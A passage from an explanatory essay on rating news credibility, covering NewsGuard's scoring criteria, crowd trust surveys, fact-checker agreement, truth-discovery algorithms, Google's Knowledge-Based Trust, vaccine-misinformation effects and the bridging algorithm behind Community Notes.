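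The points below come from NewsGuard's *Website Rating Process and Criteria*, in the version of April 2026.

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Does not publish false or egregiously misleading content at a significant level | 22 |
| Gathers and presents information responsibly | 18 |
| Has effective practices for correcting errors | 12.5 |
| Handles the difference between news and opinion responsibly | 12.5 |
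| Avoids deceptive headlines | 10 |
| Discloses ownership and financing | 7.5 |
| Clearly labels advertising | 7.5 |
| Reveals who is in charge and any conflicts of interest | 5 |
| Names its writers, with contact or biographical details | 5 |

NewsGuard gives a site all the points for a criterion or none. It admits that this makes its scores somewhat less precise but considers partial credit unworkable across thousands of sites. If an analyst thinks a site may fail a criterion, NewsGuard asks the publisher for comment. A senior editor and both chief executives review every rating before publication. Satire sites and platforms that mostly carry users' posts get a description but no score.

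The conservative magazine *National Review* has 92.5 points, according to Truthdig's *Trump’s FTC Wages War on Media Criticism*, an opinion article that relays scores from a *Wall Street Journal* editorial. Only one combination of failures gives that total. The magazine must have lost a single 7.5-point criterion, either ownership or advertising, and passed the other eight:

22 + 18 + 12.5 + 12.5 + 10 + 7.5 + 5 + 5 = 92.5

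NewsGuard labels a site "Credible with Exceptions" if it scores 60 to 74 points and "Proceed with Caution" if it scores 40 to 59. A site that fails the two largest criteria but passes everything else scores exactly 60, so it could publish seriously false content and still be labeled "Credible with Exceptions". A site that publishes nothing false but fails on corrections, opinion, headlines and ownership would score 57.5 and be labeled "Proceed with Caution". Both results follow from how NewsGuard weights its criteria, since it gives points for openness about who runs a site as well as for accuracy.

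The 22-point criterion has also grown wider. *Reliability Estimation of News Media Sources* (2024) lists it as not repeatedly publishing false content. The current text extends this to facts presented so selectively that an average reader would get a badly distorted picture. That would cover some of the accurate but sceptical vaccine stories that Allen studied, if an outlet ran enough of them, but it also requires an analyst to judge what an average reader would conclude.

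Publishers can respond to a score like this, just as authors respond to reply weights. NewsGuard says that more than 2,000 sites have improved their practices after dealing with its analysts. A site can gain up to 17.5 points by naming its owner and editor and adding its writers' biographies, without changing its reporting. Readers benefit from knowing who owns a site, but the higher score is little evidence that its articles are more accurate. The corrections criterion is harder to meet just for the score, because a site that corrects errors only when NewsGuard points them out can still fail it.

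### Asking the public

In January 2018 Facebook announced that it would favour news sources its users trusted. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, said the company was not comfortable deciding which sources those were itself, and doubted that outside experts would solve the problem of objectivity. BuzzFeed News obtained the two-question survey Facebook used to measure trust. Users answered whether they recognized a website and how much they trusted it, from "entirely" to "not at all".

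Zuckerberg said that Facebook would leave out people who didn't know a source, so that its trust score was

Trust score = people who trust the source ÷ people who know the source

A source's trust score depends heavily on whether it is measured among everyone or only among people who know the source. Suppose 90 per cent of people know a national newspaper and 54 per cent trust it, while 5 per cent know a fiercely partisan website and 3.5 per cent trust it. Among people who know each source, 60 per cent trust the newspaper and 70 per cent trust the website, because hardly anyone except its fans has heard of the website. Among all people, the newspaper leads by 54 per cent to 3.5. Facebook said it was looking for trust from a broad range of people, which would limit this problem, but it did not publish a formula that outsiders could check.

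The psychologists Gordon Pennycook and David Rand tested the idea in a 2019 paper. In two surveys, 1,010 and 970 Americans rated their familiarity with and trust in sixty sources, which ranged from mainstream outlets to highly partisan websites and sites that made stories up. Republicans trusted mainstream outlets less than Democrats did. But with equal weight for each party, the public's average ratings correlated at 0.90 with those of professional fact-checkers, where 1 is a perfect match. The crowd did much worse when the researchers excluded people who didn't know a source, as Facebook had planned to do, because people's distrust of unfamiliar sources was useful evidence.

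The same distrust would count against an honest website that opened last month. Also, nobody had a reason to manipulate the opinions the surveys measured, but once trust ratings decide how many readers a publisher gets, the publisher can ask its followers to vote. According to the research quoted by Nieman Lab, no one had yet shown that such ratings would stay reliable.

### How far the ratings agree

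Lin and colleagues compared six sets of expert ratings, which together covered 11,520 websites. The sets included ratings from NewsGuard, the rating organizations Media Bias/Fact Check and Ad Fontes Media, and Pennycook and Rand's fact-checkers. Correlations between pairs of sets ranged from 0.32 to 0.86. The low end is probably due in part to the Iffy index, which lists only unreliable sites. To include it, the researchers gave a score of 1 to every site it didn't list, including one called What Does It Mean, which the fact-checkers had rated 0.

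They put all scores on a scale from 0 to 1. "Academic list" in the table below means an earlier set that Lasser and other researchers compiled.

| Outlet | Media Bias/Fact Check | Ad Fontes Media | Fact-checkers | Academic list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times | 0.83 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| USA Today | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| Fox News | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Common Dreams | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.38 |
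| Newsmax | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.14 | 0.00 |

The experts mostly rank the outlets in a similar order, but they disagree sharply about Common Dreams, a progressive news site. They also use their scales differently. A threshold of 0.60 would hide 80 per cent of the sites that the fact-checkers rated but only 29 per cent of those that Ad Fontes rated, partly because most of the fact-checkers' sixty sites were poor. Still, an engineer who swapped one set of ratings for another and kept the same threshold would hide a different group of publishers.

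Lühring, Metzler and colleagues (2025), in *Best practices for source-based research on misinformation and news trustworthiness using NewsGuard*, found that NewsGuard's ratings have changed little since 2022, particularly in the United States and four other large markets. They advise researchers against just dividing sources into trustworthy and untrustworthy. According to a summary of the paper, a few heavily shared outlets, such as Breitbart and the German newspaper *Bild*, score close to the cutoff of 60, and a small revision to one of those scores can reclassify a very large number of links. Fox News has crossed the cutoff, rising from 57 in the 2022 data that Lin and colleagues used to 69.5 in the scores that Truthdig relays.

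Language models produce ratings similar to NewsGuard's. In *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (2025), three models identified 85 to 97 per cent of the sources that NewsGuard considers unreliable. Measured against NewsGuard's ratings, the models' errors varied with an outlet's politics. But the models' training data may have included NewsGuard's published judgements, or articles about them, so the agreement doesn't independently confirm NewsGuard's ratings.

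Human raters have a similar problem, because people with the same training can share the same mistakes. Suppose each rating is a sum of three independent parts:

Rating = true quality + shared bias + the rater's own error

Raters may agree partly because they share a bias, such as a preference for outlets that look like traditional newsrooms. If true quality accounts for 80 per cent of the variation in ratings and individual errors for the rest, two raters' scores correlate at 0.8 with each other and at about 0.89 with true quality. If quality accounts for only 30 per cent, shared bias for 50 and individual errors for 20, the raters' scores still correlate at 0.8 with each other, but their correlation with true quality drops to 0.55. Averaging the scores of a hundred such raters would raise that only to 0.61, because averaging cancels individual errors but not shared bias.

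Lin and colleagues say that a bias present in all six sets would survive in their combined rating, but they think the agreement between the sets suggests that the differences between outlets are real. That is hard to dispute for the extremes, since only a very strange bias would put Reuters at the top and Natural News at the bottom. For outlets in the middle, a better test would be to check the claims in random articles from each one and compare the error rates with the ratings.

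### True stories from bad outlets and false ones from good outlets

Even a fair source rating is an average, and individual articles differ from it. In May 2023 the *Washington Post* reported that Donald Trump's media company had paid a $240,000 loan referral fee. The Daily Record's *Judge rules for The Washington Post in $3.8B defamation suit* (2026) reports that evidence gathered for the company's defamation suit established that it had not paid the fee, and that the newspaper corrected the article in May 2026. The judge ruled for the newspaper because the company had not shown that the newspaper knowingly or recklessly published a falsehood. According to a *New York Post* editorial quoted by Truthdig, NewsGuard gives the *Washington Post* a perfect 100. One wrong detail doesn't make that score unfair, since the criterion is about what a site does at a significant level. But a ranking system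 that relied only on the score would have treated this article the same as any other from the newspaper.

Large outlets can publish more errors in total than small, unreliable ones. Suppose a reputable newspaper publishes 50,000 articles a year and 1 per cent contain a serious error, while a disreputable website publishes 1,000 and 40 per cent are false. Hiding the website removes 400 false articles along with 600 sound ones, but leaves the newspaper's 500 flawed articles, which probably reach many more readers than the website's.

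Some of those 600 sound articles may be copies. Lin and colleagues note that low-quality sites often republish reports from the Associated Press and other good sources. In the flood example, with equal weights, the agency report came first with a score of 0.75. If a website with a source rating of 0.20 had published the same text at the same moment, with everything else equal, the report would have scored 0.56, ranking below both the angry column and the unverified video.

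A new outlet has no record to rate. NewsGuard lets sites less than a year old pass its corrections criterion without having published any corrections, provided its analysts find no clearly false claims. But a site gets no score until an analyst reviews it, and until then the engineers must assign it a default score. A low default keeps out a new scam site, but also a new site started by reporters who have just left a failing newspaper. Science Feedback's *Consensus Credibility Scores* combines lists of rated publishers with ratings of individual pages, though a new outlet may have neither.

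NewsGuard points out another weakness in its own system. In countries where journalists are in danger, a professional outlet that withholds its writers' names for their safety loses 5 points, so it can score no higher than 95.

### Are the ratings politically biased?

Conservatives in the United States have accused NewsGuard of favouring liberal outlets. In an Associated Press report carried by WTOP, a spokesman for the television network Newsmax called Brill a Democratic activist and donor who had started the company to deprive conservative media of advertising. The Media Research Center, a conservative group, has published studies contending that NewsGuard tends to rate liberal outlets higher. Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Drops NewsGuard Probe After Yearlong Dispute* (2026) reports that the US Federal Trade Commission also investigated NewsGuard, until it withdrew its demand for documents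 in April 2026.

NewsGuard answers that its criteria are apolitical and that there is no liberal or conservative way to publish corrections. Brill denies donating to politicians and says his only political work was for a Republican mayor of New York when he was a student. The company also points out that Fox News has sometimes scored higher than its liberal competitor MSNBC, now MS NOW.

The total scores that Truthdig relays reveal which of the two largest criteria an outlet passed, because those two are worth 22 and 18 points and all the others are worth multiples of 2.5.

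| Outlet | Score | False content (22 points) | Responsible reporting (18 points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Review | 92.5 | Pass | Pass |
| CNN | 80 | Pass | Pass |
| Fox News | 69.5 | Pass | Fail |
| MS NOW | 49.5 | Pass | Fail |
| Newsmax | 20 | Fail | Fail |

These scores rule out the crude charge that NewsGuard simply marks conservatives down, but they don't rule out a bias that shows up in averages. *Best Practices for Source-Based Research on News Trustworthiness* (Luehring, Metzler and colleagues, 2025), the slides for a talk about their study, reports that right-leaning sources do score lower on average. The gap could arise because those outlets follow worse practices, or because analysts are quicker to find a conservative claim "egregiously misleading". A missing corrections page is easy to verify whatever an analyst's politics, but NewsGuard's definition of the false-content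 criterion, which carries the most points, refers to the company's own judgement.

*NewsGuard study finds no bias against conservative news outlets*, a press release from the Complexity Science Hub, a Vienna research institute involved in the study, makes a broader claim in its title than its evidence supports. The researchers checked which news sites were missing from NewsGuard's database and found no political slant in the omissions. They attribute the low scores on the right to small partisan sites that lack editorial practices and transparency. That is plausible, but a check for missing sites can't show whether analysts treat the sites they do rate equally. The researchers say on their slides that outsiders can't reproduce or validate NewsGuard's ratings.

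## Checking claims for truth

Somebody has to check individual claims to find errors such as the *Washington Post*'s mistake about the $240,000 loan fee, which a source rating could not have revealed. Fact-checkers do this and publish a *verdict* on each claim, such as "false" or "missing context". A ranking system can use these verdicts as a proxy for truth.

Ballotpedia's *The methodologies of fact-checking*, an archived guide, describes how three US organizations check claims, from selecting a topic to giving a verdict. A fact-checker chooses a claim, decides what it means, gathers evidence and reaches a verdict. A platform then decides what to do with posts that make the claim. All five steps allow discretion, even when the claim looks simple.

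### Five decisions about one claim

*"Fact-checking" fact checkers* (Lee, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) describes a claim that two fact-checkers rated differently. In a 2014 column, the American politician Ben Carson wrote that "anyone caught involved in voter fraud" should lose his citizenship and be deported immediately. A claim later circulated that Carson had said this about illegal immigrants caught voting, which made him look foolish because they have no US citizenship to lose. The fact-checking website Snopes rated the claim "Mostly True", while PolitiFact, which specializes in political statements, rated it "Mostly False".

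To choose what to check, PolitiFact looks for statements that are verifiable, significant, possibly misleading and likely to spread, and that would make a typical person wonder whether they are true. Markowitz, Levine and colleagues (2023) list these criteria in *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers* and note that other organizations choose differently. Snopes mostly follows its readers' interest, and FactCheck.org usually stops work on a claim once it appears to be true. If a politician makes ten claims and nine are true, a checker that does this may publish only its check of the false one.

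Most claims are never fact-checked. According to Duke Reporters' Lab's *Vast gaps in fact-checking across the U.S. allow politicians to elude scrutiny*, local US outlets checked more than 1,300 claims between January 2022 and that year's election but left thousands more unchecked. A ranking system therefore can't treat the lack of a fact-check as evidence for or against a post.

Before rating a statement, PolitiFact's journalists ask whether there is another way to read it, according to the American Press Institute. This is sensible, but careful readers can still disagree about what a statement means. Snopes took Carson's "anyone" to mean illegal immigrants, while PolitiFact argued that it could include any American.

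**Gathering evidence.** Evidence is often a problem for fact-checkers, though not in this case, since both organizations worked from the same column. On 9 April 2021 Snopes gave an "Unproven" rating to the claim that the rapper DMX had received a COVID-19 vaccine days before his heart attack. Three days later PolitiFact rated it "False". Fact-checkers also have to decide what to say when nobody has produced any evidence. In August 2025 FactCheck.org wrote in a headline that there was "no evidence" that US job numbers were rigged. AEI, a US think tank, published an opinion article objecting that nobody can search all existing information. The objection is correct if the headline is read literally, but most readers would take it to mean that the people making the accusation hadn't supported it, which a reporter can check.

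Fact-checkers rate claims on different scales. PolitiFact has six ratings, from "True" to "Pants on Fire". Snopes has a five-point scale plus labels such as "Miscaptioned" and "Satire". The *Washington Post*'s Fact Checker gives one to four Pinocchios. Poynter (2017), the journalism institute that owned PolitiFact, called assigning a rating "an editorial, not a scientific, method". In the appendix *Rating preference across authors*, Lee and colleagues show that some Snopes writers more often give ratings at the ends of the scale, while others more often choose "Mixture". This may be because the writers cover different kinds of claims.

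**Turning the verdict into a ranking.** Facebook began working with outside fact-checkers in December 2016 and limited the reach of posts they had debunked (Poynter, 2018). Suppose, using invented numbers, that a platform multiplies a post's score by 1 if its claim is "Mostly True" and by 0.5 if it is "Mostly False". A post about Carson with a score of 0.60 keeps that score under Snopes's verdict and ranks above a rival post with 0.45. Under PolitiFact's verdict, its score drops to 0.30 and it ranks below the rival. The platform also has to decide how certain it must be before it demotes anything.

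Software must then find other posts that make the same claim in different words. Lee and colleagues built a simple program that compares wording and tested it on pairs of claims that people had labelled. According to the appendix *Matching claims*, 75 per cent of the matches it reported were correct, and it found 69 per cent of the real matches. On new claims, it paired "Five people died" in the US Capitol riot with "Only one person died". Current language models would probably do better, but a platform that makes this mistake demotes a correct post because a claim that contradicts it was judged false.

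Fact-checking also costs money. Meta, Facebook's owner, supplied more than 45 per cent of the industry's revenue as of 2024, according to AEI. It ended its US fact-checking programme in early 2025. Duke Reporters' Lab's *2026 census* reports that three-quarters of the more than 100 fact-checkers in an international survey called themselves financially vulnerable or in crisis.

### Can fact-checking be objective?

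In *The Epistemology of Fact Checking* (2013), the political scientists Uscinski and Butler argue that fact-checkers' methods are unsound. They object that fact-checkers treat a statement containing several facts as one fact, and rate predictions before anyone can know the outcome. They attribute these habits to an assumption that facts are never open to interpretation, so that a politician who disagrees with the fact-checker must be lying.

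Amazeen (2015), in *Revisiting the Epistemology of Fact-Checking*, replied that some of the critics' examples came from organizations that don't check facts regularly or consistently. She argued that the critics had chosen unrepresentative examples, as they had accused fact-checkers of doing, and had given no numbers for some of their criticisms. She presented a study in which fact-checkers' verdicts were highly consistent, and concluded that fact-checking has a role as long as politicians continue to deceive people in unambiguous ways.

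In *The Epistemology of Fact Checking (Is Still Naïve)*, Uscinski (2015) replied that shared political bias could explain this consistency just as well as shared access to the truth. He also thought Amazeen had ignored the difference between facts that anyone can verify and claims about the future or the causes of social and economic events.

Both sides have a point, but about different kinds of claims. Public records can settle whether Congress raised its own pay in 2022, but not whether a tax cut caused a recovery. Four experts who agree about the tax cut may share a bias from similar training, so their agreement isn't proof of accuracy, and the same is true of source ratings. But Uscinski's argument doesn't show that the verdicts are wrong, and readers can usually check simple claims themselves by following the links.

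Markowitz and three colleagues each independently checked ten statements that both PolitiFact and the *Post* had already covered, without using any published fact-check. All four agreed on eight statements, and three of the four agreed on the other two. Ten statements is a very small sample, though, and four academics could share a bias.

*The importance of epistemology for the study of misinformation* (Uscinski, Littrell and Klofstad, 2024) suggests that researchers call content that fact-checkers have judged false "disputed by fact-checkers" unless they can show that it is false. A ranking system could use the same label. It is accurate even when the fact-checkers are mistaken, and it shows readers whose judgement lowered the post.

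### How often fact-checkers agree

In published studies, agreement between fact-checkers ranges from almost perfect to much weaker. The high figures come from political advertisements. The American Press Institute's *Fact-checker agreement during U.S. presidential campaigns* covers 53 claims from 2008 and 97 from 2012 that at least two of FactCheck.org, PolitiFact and the *Post*'s Fact Checker had examined. The organizations reached similar conclusions 95 to 100 per cent of the time. The 2012 percentages imply about two disagreements in 97 claims.

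Chloe Lim published a less reassuring comparison in 2018, using 1,178 PolitiFact articles and 325 from the *Post* about statements by the 2016 presidential candidates. Two readers found only 77 statements that both organizations had checked. The verdicts agreed on obvious truths and falsehoods, but much less often on statements in the middle of the scale.

Lee and colleagues used a far larger sample of 11,639 Snopes articles and 10,710 PolitiFact articles, published between January 2016 and August 2022. Their program found 749 Snopes claims that matched claims checked by PolitiFact. The two sites gave identical ratings to 521 of these (69.6 per cent). The researchers then read the other 228 pairs to find out why the ratings differed.

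| Reason for the difference | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Snopes has more detailed ratings | 98 |
| The two organizations focused on different aspects | 59 |
| The claims were similar, but the key fact differed | 57 |
| One organization checked earlier, with less evidence | 13 |
| Real contradiction | 1 |

The one contradiction was the Carson case. Lee and colleagues conclude that the two organizations agree closely, which is fair if the question is whether they contradict each other about the facts, but too generous for a ranking system. One of the 59 pairs with a different focus concerned the claim that Congress had given itself a 21 per cent pay raise. Both organizations knew that salaries hadn't changed since 2009, but Snopes rated the claim "False", while PolitiFact rated it "Mostly False" because lawmakers' office budgets had gone up. Under the invented multipliers, that difference makes one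 post's score two and a half times the other's.

The researchers also read only the pairs with different ratings. Some of the 521 agreements may be between claims that were not really the same, since the program makes mistakes and most checked claims are false anyway. Two organizations that called 85 per cent of claims false at random would still give the same answer 74.5 per cent of the time (0.85² + 0.15²). Statisticians correct for this with Cohen's kappa:

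κ = (observed agreement − agreement by chance) / (1 − agreement by chance)

If chance agreement is 74.5 per cent, observed agreement of 95 per cent gives a kappa of 0.80, but observed agreement of 80 per cent gives a kappa of only 0.22.

Markowitz and colleagues compared how severely PolitiFact and the *Post* rated statements Donald Trump made as president. For the 109 statements that both had rated, the correlation was 0.45. The two organizations agreed almost perfectly on statements that PolitiFact rated "Pants on Fire", but statements it rated "Half True" received a seemingly random number of Pinocchios from the *Post*. The *Post* data contained only statements with two or more Pinocchios, a narrow range that tends to lower the correlation and limits what the study can show about agreement on true statements.

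These results conflict less than they seem to, because the share of borderline claims explains much of the difference. Suppose two fact-checkers agree on 98 per cent of clear-cut claims and 40 per cent of borderline ones. The same two people would then produce these results:

| Share of borderline claims in the sample | Overall agreement |
|---|---|
| 5% | 95% |
| 30% | 81% |
| 80% | 52% |

Researchers will report high agreement between fact-checkers if they leave out half-truths or count "False" and "Mostly False" as the same verdict, and low agreement if they include half-truths and require identical ratings. It is also easier for fact-checkers to reach "similar conclusions" than to choose the same point on a six-point scale.

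A platform that demotes only outright falsehoods can rely on verdicts that most professional fact-checkers would share. If it also demotes half-truths, the result will depend much more on which fact-checking organization it hired. Panels of laypeople may help with the volume of work. *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021) found that small, politically balanced groups agreed with professionals about as well as the professionals agreed with one another.

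### Inferring truth from who says what

Some automatic methods, which computer scientists call truth discovery, work without verdicts. They assume that a source deserves trust if its claims are true, and that a claim deserves belief if trusted sources make it. Because each judgment depends on the other, the software starts with a guess and repeats the calculation, much as PageRank does with links.

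Suppose three sources in the flooded town answer three questions, and the blog is wrong every time.

| Question | Water authority | News agency | Town blog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which bank must boil its water? | East | East | West |
| How high did the river rise? | 5.2 m | 5.2 m | 6.2 m |
| What happened to the bridge? | – | Closed | Collapsed |

In a simple version of the method, the belief in an answer is the total trust of the sources that give it, divided by the total trust of all the sources that answer the question. A source's trust is the average belief in its answers.

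In the first round all three sources have equal trust. Two of the three say "east", so belief in that answer is 2/3, or 0.67, and the same is true of 5.2 metres. The two answers about the bridge tie at 0.50 each. Each source's new trust is the average belief in its answers. The authority gets 0.67, the agency gets (0.67 + 0.67 + 0.50) / 3 = 0.61, and the blog gets (0.33 + 0.33 + 0.50) / 3 = 0.39.

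The second round uses these new values. Belief in "east" rises to (0.67 + 0.61) / (0.67 + 0.61 + 0.39) = 0.77. The tie over the bridge breaks, with 0.61 for "closed" and 0.39 for "collapsed", although nobody has supplied new information about the bridge. The agency's claim scores higher because the agency agreed with the authority about other things.

If two websites copy everything from the blog, the software counts five sources, three of which give "west". The next table shows the results of both calculations.

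| | No copies, round 1 | No copies, round 2 | Two copies, round 1 | Two copies, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in "east" | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Belief in "closed" | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Trust in the authority | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Trust in the agency | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| Trust in the blog | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.65 | 0.76 |

The copied errors score higher than the correct claims, and the second round makes this worse because the copies raise trust in the blog, which then raises belief in its errors. The body that issued the boil-water notice ends up with a trust score of 0.28 on its own notice.

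Software should count copies as one source, which requires detecting them. Shared mistakes are the best clue. Suppose two independent sources are each wrong 20 per cent of the time and there are ten equally likely wrong answers. They will both be right 64 per cent of the time, but will give the same wrong answer only 0.4 per cent of the time (0.2 × 0.2 ÷ 10). Several identical errors are therefore strong evidence of copying. Xin Luna Dong, Laure Berti-Équille and Divesh Srivastava developed this idea in 2009. However, the software must already have some idea which answers are wrong, and copied errors may have led it to accept wrong answers as right.

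Fact-checkers face a mild form of the same problem, because two verdicts on one claim don't always come from independent investigations. PolitiFact's article rating the DMX claim, for example, cited the earlier Snopes check.

### Google's Knowledge-Based Trust

*Knowledge-Based Trust*, a 2015 paper by Dong and colleagues at Google, describes a system for judging web pages by whether their facts are correct instead of by their links. Software extracted 2.8 billion facts from the web in a three-part form, such as (Barack Obama, nationality, United States), and the researchers used them to estimate the trustworthiness of 119 million pages.

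Extraction software makes many mistakes, and a page shouldn't lose trust because a program misread it. The model therefore estimated two probabilities for each fact, one that the page really stated it and one that it was true. In simplified form, a page's score is

Trust = Σ (P(stated) × P(true)) / Σ P(stated)

For example, a system might extract three facts from a page. The first two each have a 0.9 probability of having been on the page, and their probabilities of being true are 0.95 and 0.90. The third is certainly false, but there is only a 0.1 probability that the page stated it. A plain average of the three probabilities of truth would give the page a score of 0.62. The formula weights each one by the probability that the page stated the fact, so the third counts for little and the score is (0.855 + 0.81 + 0) / 1.9 = 0.88.

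The trust scores differed a lot from PageRank scores, which are based on links. Of fifteen popular gossip sites, nearly all ranked near the top by PageRank, but all fifteen were in the bottom half by trust.

The paper said that techniques for detecting copying needed more work before they could handle billions of sources. A page could also earn a high score with correct but trivial facts, and the three-part form could not represent an argument, a forecast or a misleading emphasis. Google presented the system as research and has not announced that its search engine uses the score. The system is now more than a decade old and mainly of historical interest, because language models can process whole sentences and have removed some of the limits on extraction.

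### Tracking speakers with AI

*Design Sketches* (2025), from the research group Forethought, proposes using language models to score people and organizations by their track record. The software would compile a speaker's public statements, take a sample and sort its claims into statements of fact, predictions and promises. A model would compare statements of fact with primary sources, predictions with what happened and promises with what the speaker did. Each speaker would get a separate rating for each type of claim, possibly with a note that, for example, they are reliable on one topic but habitually overpromise on another.

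Scoring individuals with software would improve on publisher ratings in one respect, because a newspaper's score covers its best reporter and its worst columnist alike. It would also address one of Uscinski and Butler's complaints, since the software would score a prediction only after the outcome was known. Forethought thinks the technology is more or less feasible already and estimates that assessing one person might cost from a few cents to hundreds of dollars.

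Fact-checking software would still involve discretion. For vague claims, Forethought suggests a weighted average over the plausible readings. If Carson's critics scored 0.75 on Snopes's reading and 0.25 on PolitiFact's, equal weights would give them 0.50, a score neither organization would defend. For disputed subjects, Forethought suggests marking claims as controversial or letting users name the sources they trust. The second option would give the same speaker different scores for different readers, and someone would have to choose among them for a ranking system that needed a single score.

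Speakers could also protect their scores by making only dull, safe statements or by deleting old ones that turned out badly. Forethought proposes tracking deletions and giving credit for interesting claims, though "interesting" would then need its own proxy measure. The proposal is a sketch, and no results yet show how well the ratings would predict the accuracy of a speaker's next claim.

### When accurate stories do most of the damage

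Every method so far tries to establish whether claims are true. Platforms usually want to know this for a further reason, such as preventing people from refusing a vaccine because of something false they read. In a 2024 study in *Science*, Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand measured how much checking truth helps with goals like this. As mentioned earlier, they found that accurate but sceptical vaccine stories had a larger total effect than false ones.

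The researchers first ran experiments with 18,725 people in total, who saw vaccine-related headlines and said whether they intended to get vaccinated. What best predicted a headline's effect was how strongly it suggested that the vaccine was harmful, whether or not it was true. Using ratings from paid participants and machine learning, the team then estimated the effect of 13,206 links that had circulated on Facebook in early 2021. Finally they combined each estimate with the number of people who had seen the link:

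Total effect = Σ (views × estimated effect per view)

Facebook posts that fact-checkers had flagged as false received about 8.7 million views, or 0.3 per cent of the 2.7 billion views of vaccine-related links. A single *Chicago Tribune* article about a healthy doctor who died two weeks after being vaccinated reached nearly 55 million people. Flagged falsehoods lowered vaccination intentions by an estimated 0.05 percentage points per US Facebook user, while unflagged sceptical content lowered them by an estimated 2.28 points, about 46 times as much.

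If Facebook had removed every flagged post before anyone saw it, it would have prevented about 2 per cent of the estimated combined effect (0.05 / (0.05 + 2.28)). The other 98 per cent came from content that no fact-checker had called false, much of it accurate reporting by established newspapers. A platform can therefore judge every post's truth correctly and still miss most of the effect it wanted to prevent.

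Flagging may still be useful despite this figure, because Facebook was already limiting the reach of flagged posts, which is probably one reason so few people saw them. Unflagged content includes some falsehoods that fact-checkers never got to. The estimates rest on survey answers, and they cover only links, not false claims in photos or plain text. Even if these problems made the ratio ten times too high, the unflagged stories would still have had more than four times the effect of the flagged ones.

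A fact-checker could rate the article about the doctor "missing context". But they would have to decide what readers were likely to conclude from a true headline, and then say how rare such deaths were while health officials were still investigating the doctor's death.

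## Using agreement among many raters

A platform can ask hundreds of its users whether a true headline will mislead people and treat their agreement as a sign that the answer is good, whereas a fact-checker can consult a few colleagues at most. Asking users costs far less than employing professionals, and no single organization decides the answer. But users can share a bias, just as fact-checkers can, and counting their votes doesn't reveal it.

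### When the majority is right

The mathematical argument for majorities is the jury theorem, which the French mathematician and philosopher Condorcet published in 1785. A group votes on a question with one right and one wrong answer (with three or more options, majorities can contradict each other). Each voter has the same probability *p* of being right, and the voters make their mistakes independently. If *p* is above one half, the majority is right more often than a single voter, and a large enough group is almost certain to be right. For three voters,

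P(majority is right) = *p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*)

because the majority is right if all three voters are right or exactly one is wrong. With *p* = 0.6 this comes to about 0.65.

| Number of voters | Majority right if *p* = 0.6 | Majority right if *p* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

If voters are wrong more often than right, adding more of them makes the result worse.

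The theorem also fails when voters share their errors. Suppose 30 per cent of claims come with a convincing fake photograph, and each voter has a 25 per cent chance of being right about those claims and a 75 per cent chance of being right about the rest. The average voter is still right 60 per cent of the time (0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.25). But a crowd of 101 will get nearly all the ordinary claims right and nearly all the claims with fake photographs wrong. It will therefore be right about 70 per cent of the time, rather than the 98 per cent it would reach if voters' errors were independent, and a crowd of a million would do no better.

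Political loyalty has a similar effect, but it pushes the two sides in opposite directions, so a panel with equal numbers from each side can cancel some of it. Allen, Arechar and colleagues used such panels in a 2021 study of 207 articles that Facebook's software had flagged for checking. Three professional fact-checkers researched each article, while 1,128 Americans recruited online rated the articles from the headline and opening lines alone. The panels matched the professionals as closely as the professionals matched one another. That is a modest standard, given how much professionals differ over half-truths.

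In *Moderating with the Mob*, also from 2021, William Godel and colleagues reached a less favourable result. They asked ordinary people and professional fact-checkers to judge 135 popular news stories within 72 hours of publication. Neither simple voting nor machine-learning models that used the crowd's answers did as well as the professionals, and both methods worked best with respondents who knew a lot about politics. *Birdwatch*, a 2022 paper by Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, cites a third study, which found that a large enough panel of informed laypeople could outperform three expert journalists. Lay panels can clearly do useful work, but of these tests Godel's is the closest to what platforms need, because they want an answer while a story is still fresh.

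In these studies, the researchers decided who rated what. Volunteers on a social network choose what to rate, and many tend to pick posts by their political opponents.

### How Community Notes works

X's Community Notes began in January 2021 as a Twitter pilot called Birdwatch. Volunteers write short notes that correct a post or add context, other volunteers rate the notes, and software selects which notes everyone sees beneath the post. Volunteers need an account at least six months old, a verified phone number and no recent rule violations, according to Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes*. New members can only rate notes until they have helped settle the outcome of five, according to Stewart, Greenwold and Marselo (2025), in *Community Notes*.

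Raters mark a note "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful", which the software records as 1, 0.5 and 0. At first, Twitter displayed a note if at least 84 per cent of its ratings were favourable. A large group from one political side could meet that threshold on its own. On 28 February 2022, Twitter switched to *bridging*, which scores an item by the approval it gets from people who usually disagree with one another.

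To see the difference, suppose 100 raters, 90 from one political side and 10 from the other, judge three notes. Note A flatters the larger side and is factually wrong. Note B is careful but has an awkward second sentence. Note C is correct but contradicts something the smaller side badly wants to believe.

| Note | Approval, larger side | Approval, smaller side | Plain average | Average of the two sides |
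|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (wrong, partisan) | 90% | 10% | 82% | 50% |
| B (careful) | 65% | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| C (correct, rejected by one side) | 90% | 10% | 82% | 50% |

The plain average ranks A above B, because 81 of the 90 raters on one side and one of the 10 on the other approve of A. If each side counts equally, B ranks higher, with 65 percent approval to A's 50 percent. C gets the same scores as A under both methods.

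Nobody tells X's software which side a rater is on. It infers this from past ratings, using a model that predicts every rating as a sum:

Predicted rating = overall mean + rater's leniency + note's score + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The leniency term allows for people who approve of nearly everything. Each viewpoint is a position on a single line running from negative to positive numbers, which the software infers from who approved of the same notes. When a rater and a note are on the same side, the product of their positions is positive and the model predicts approval. The note's score is the approval that the other terms can't account for.

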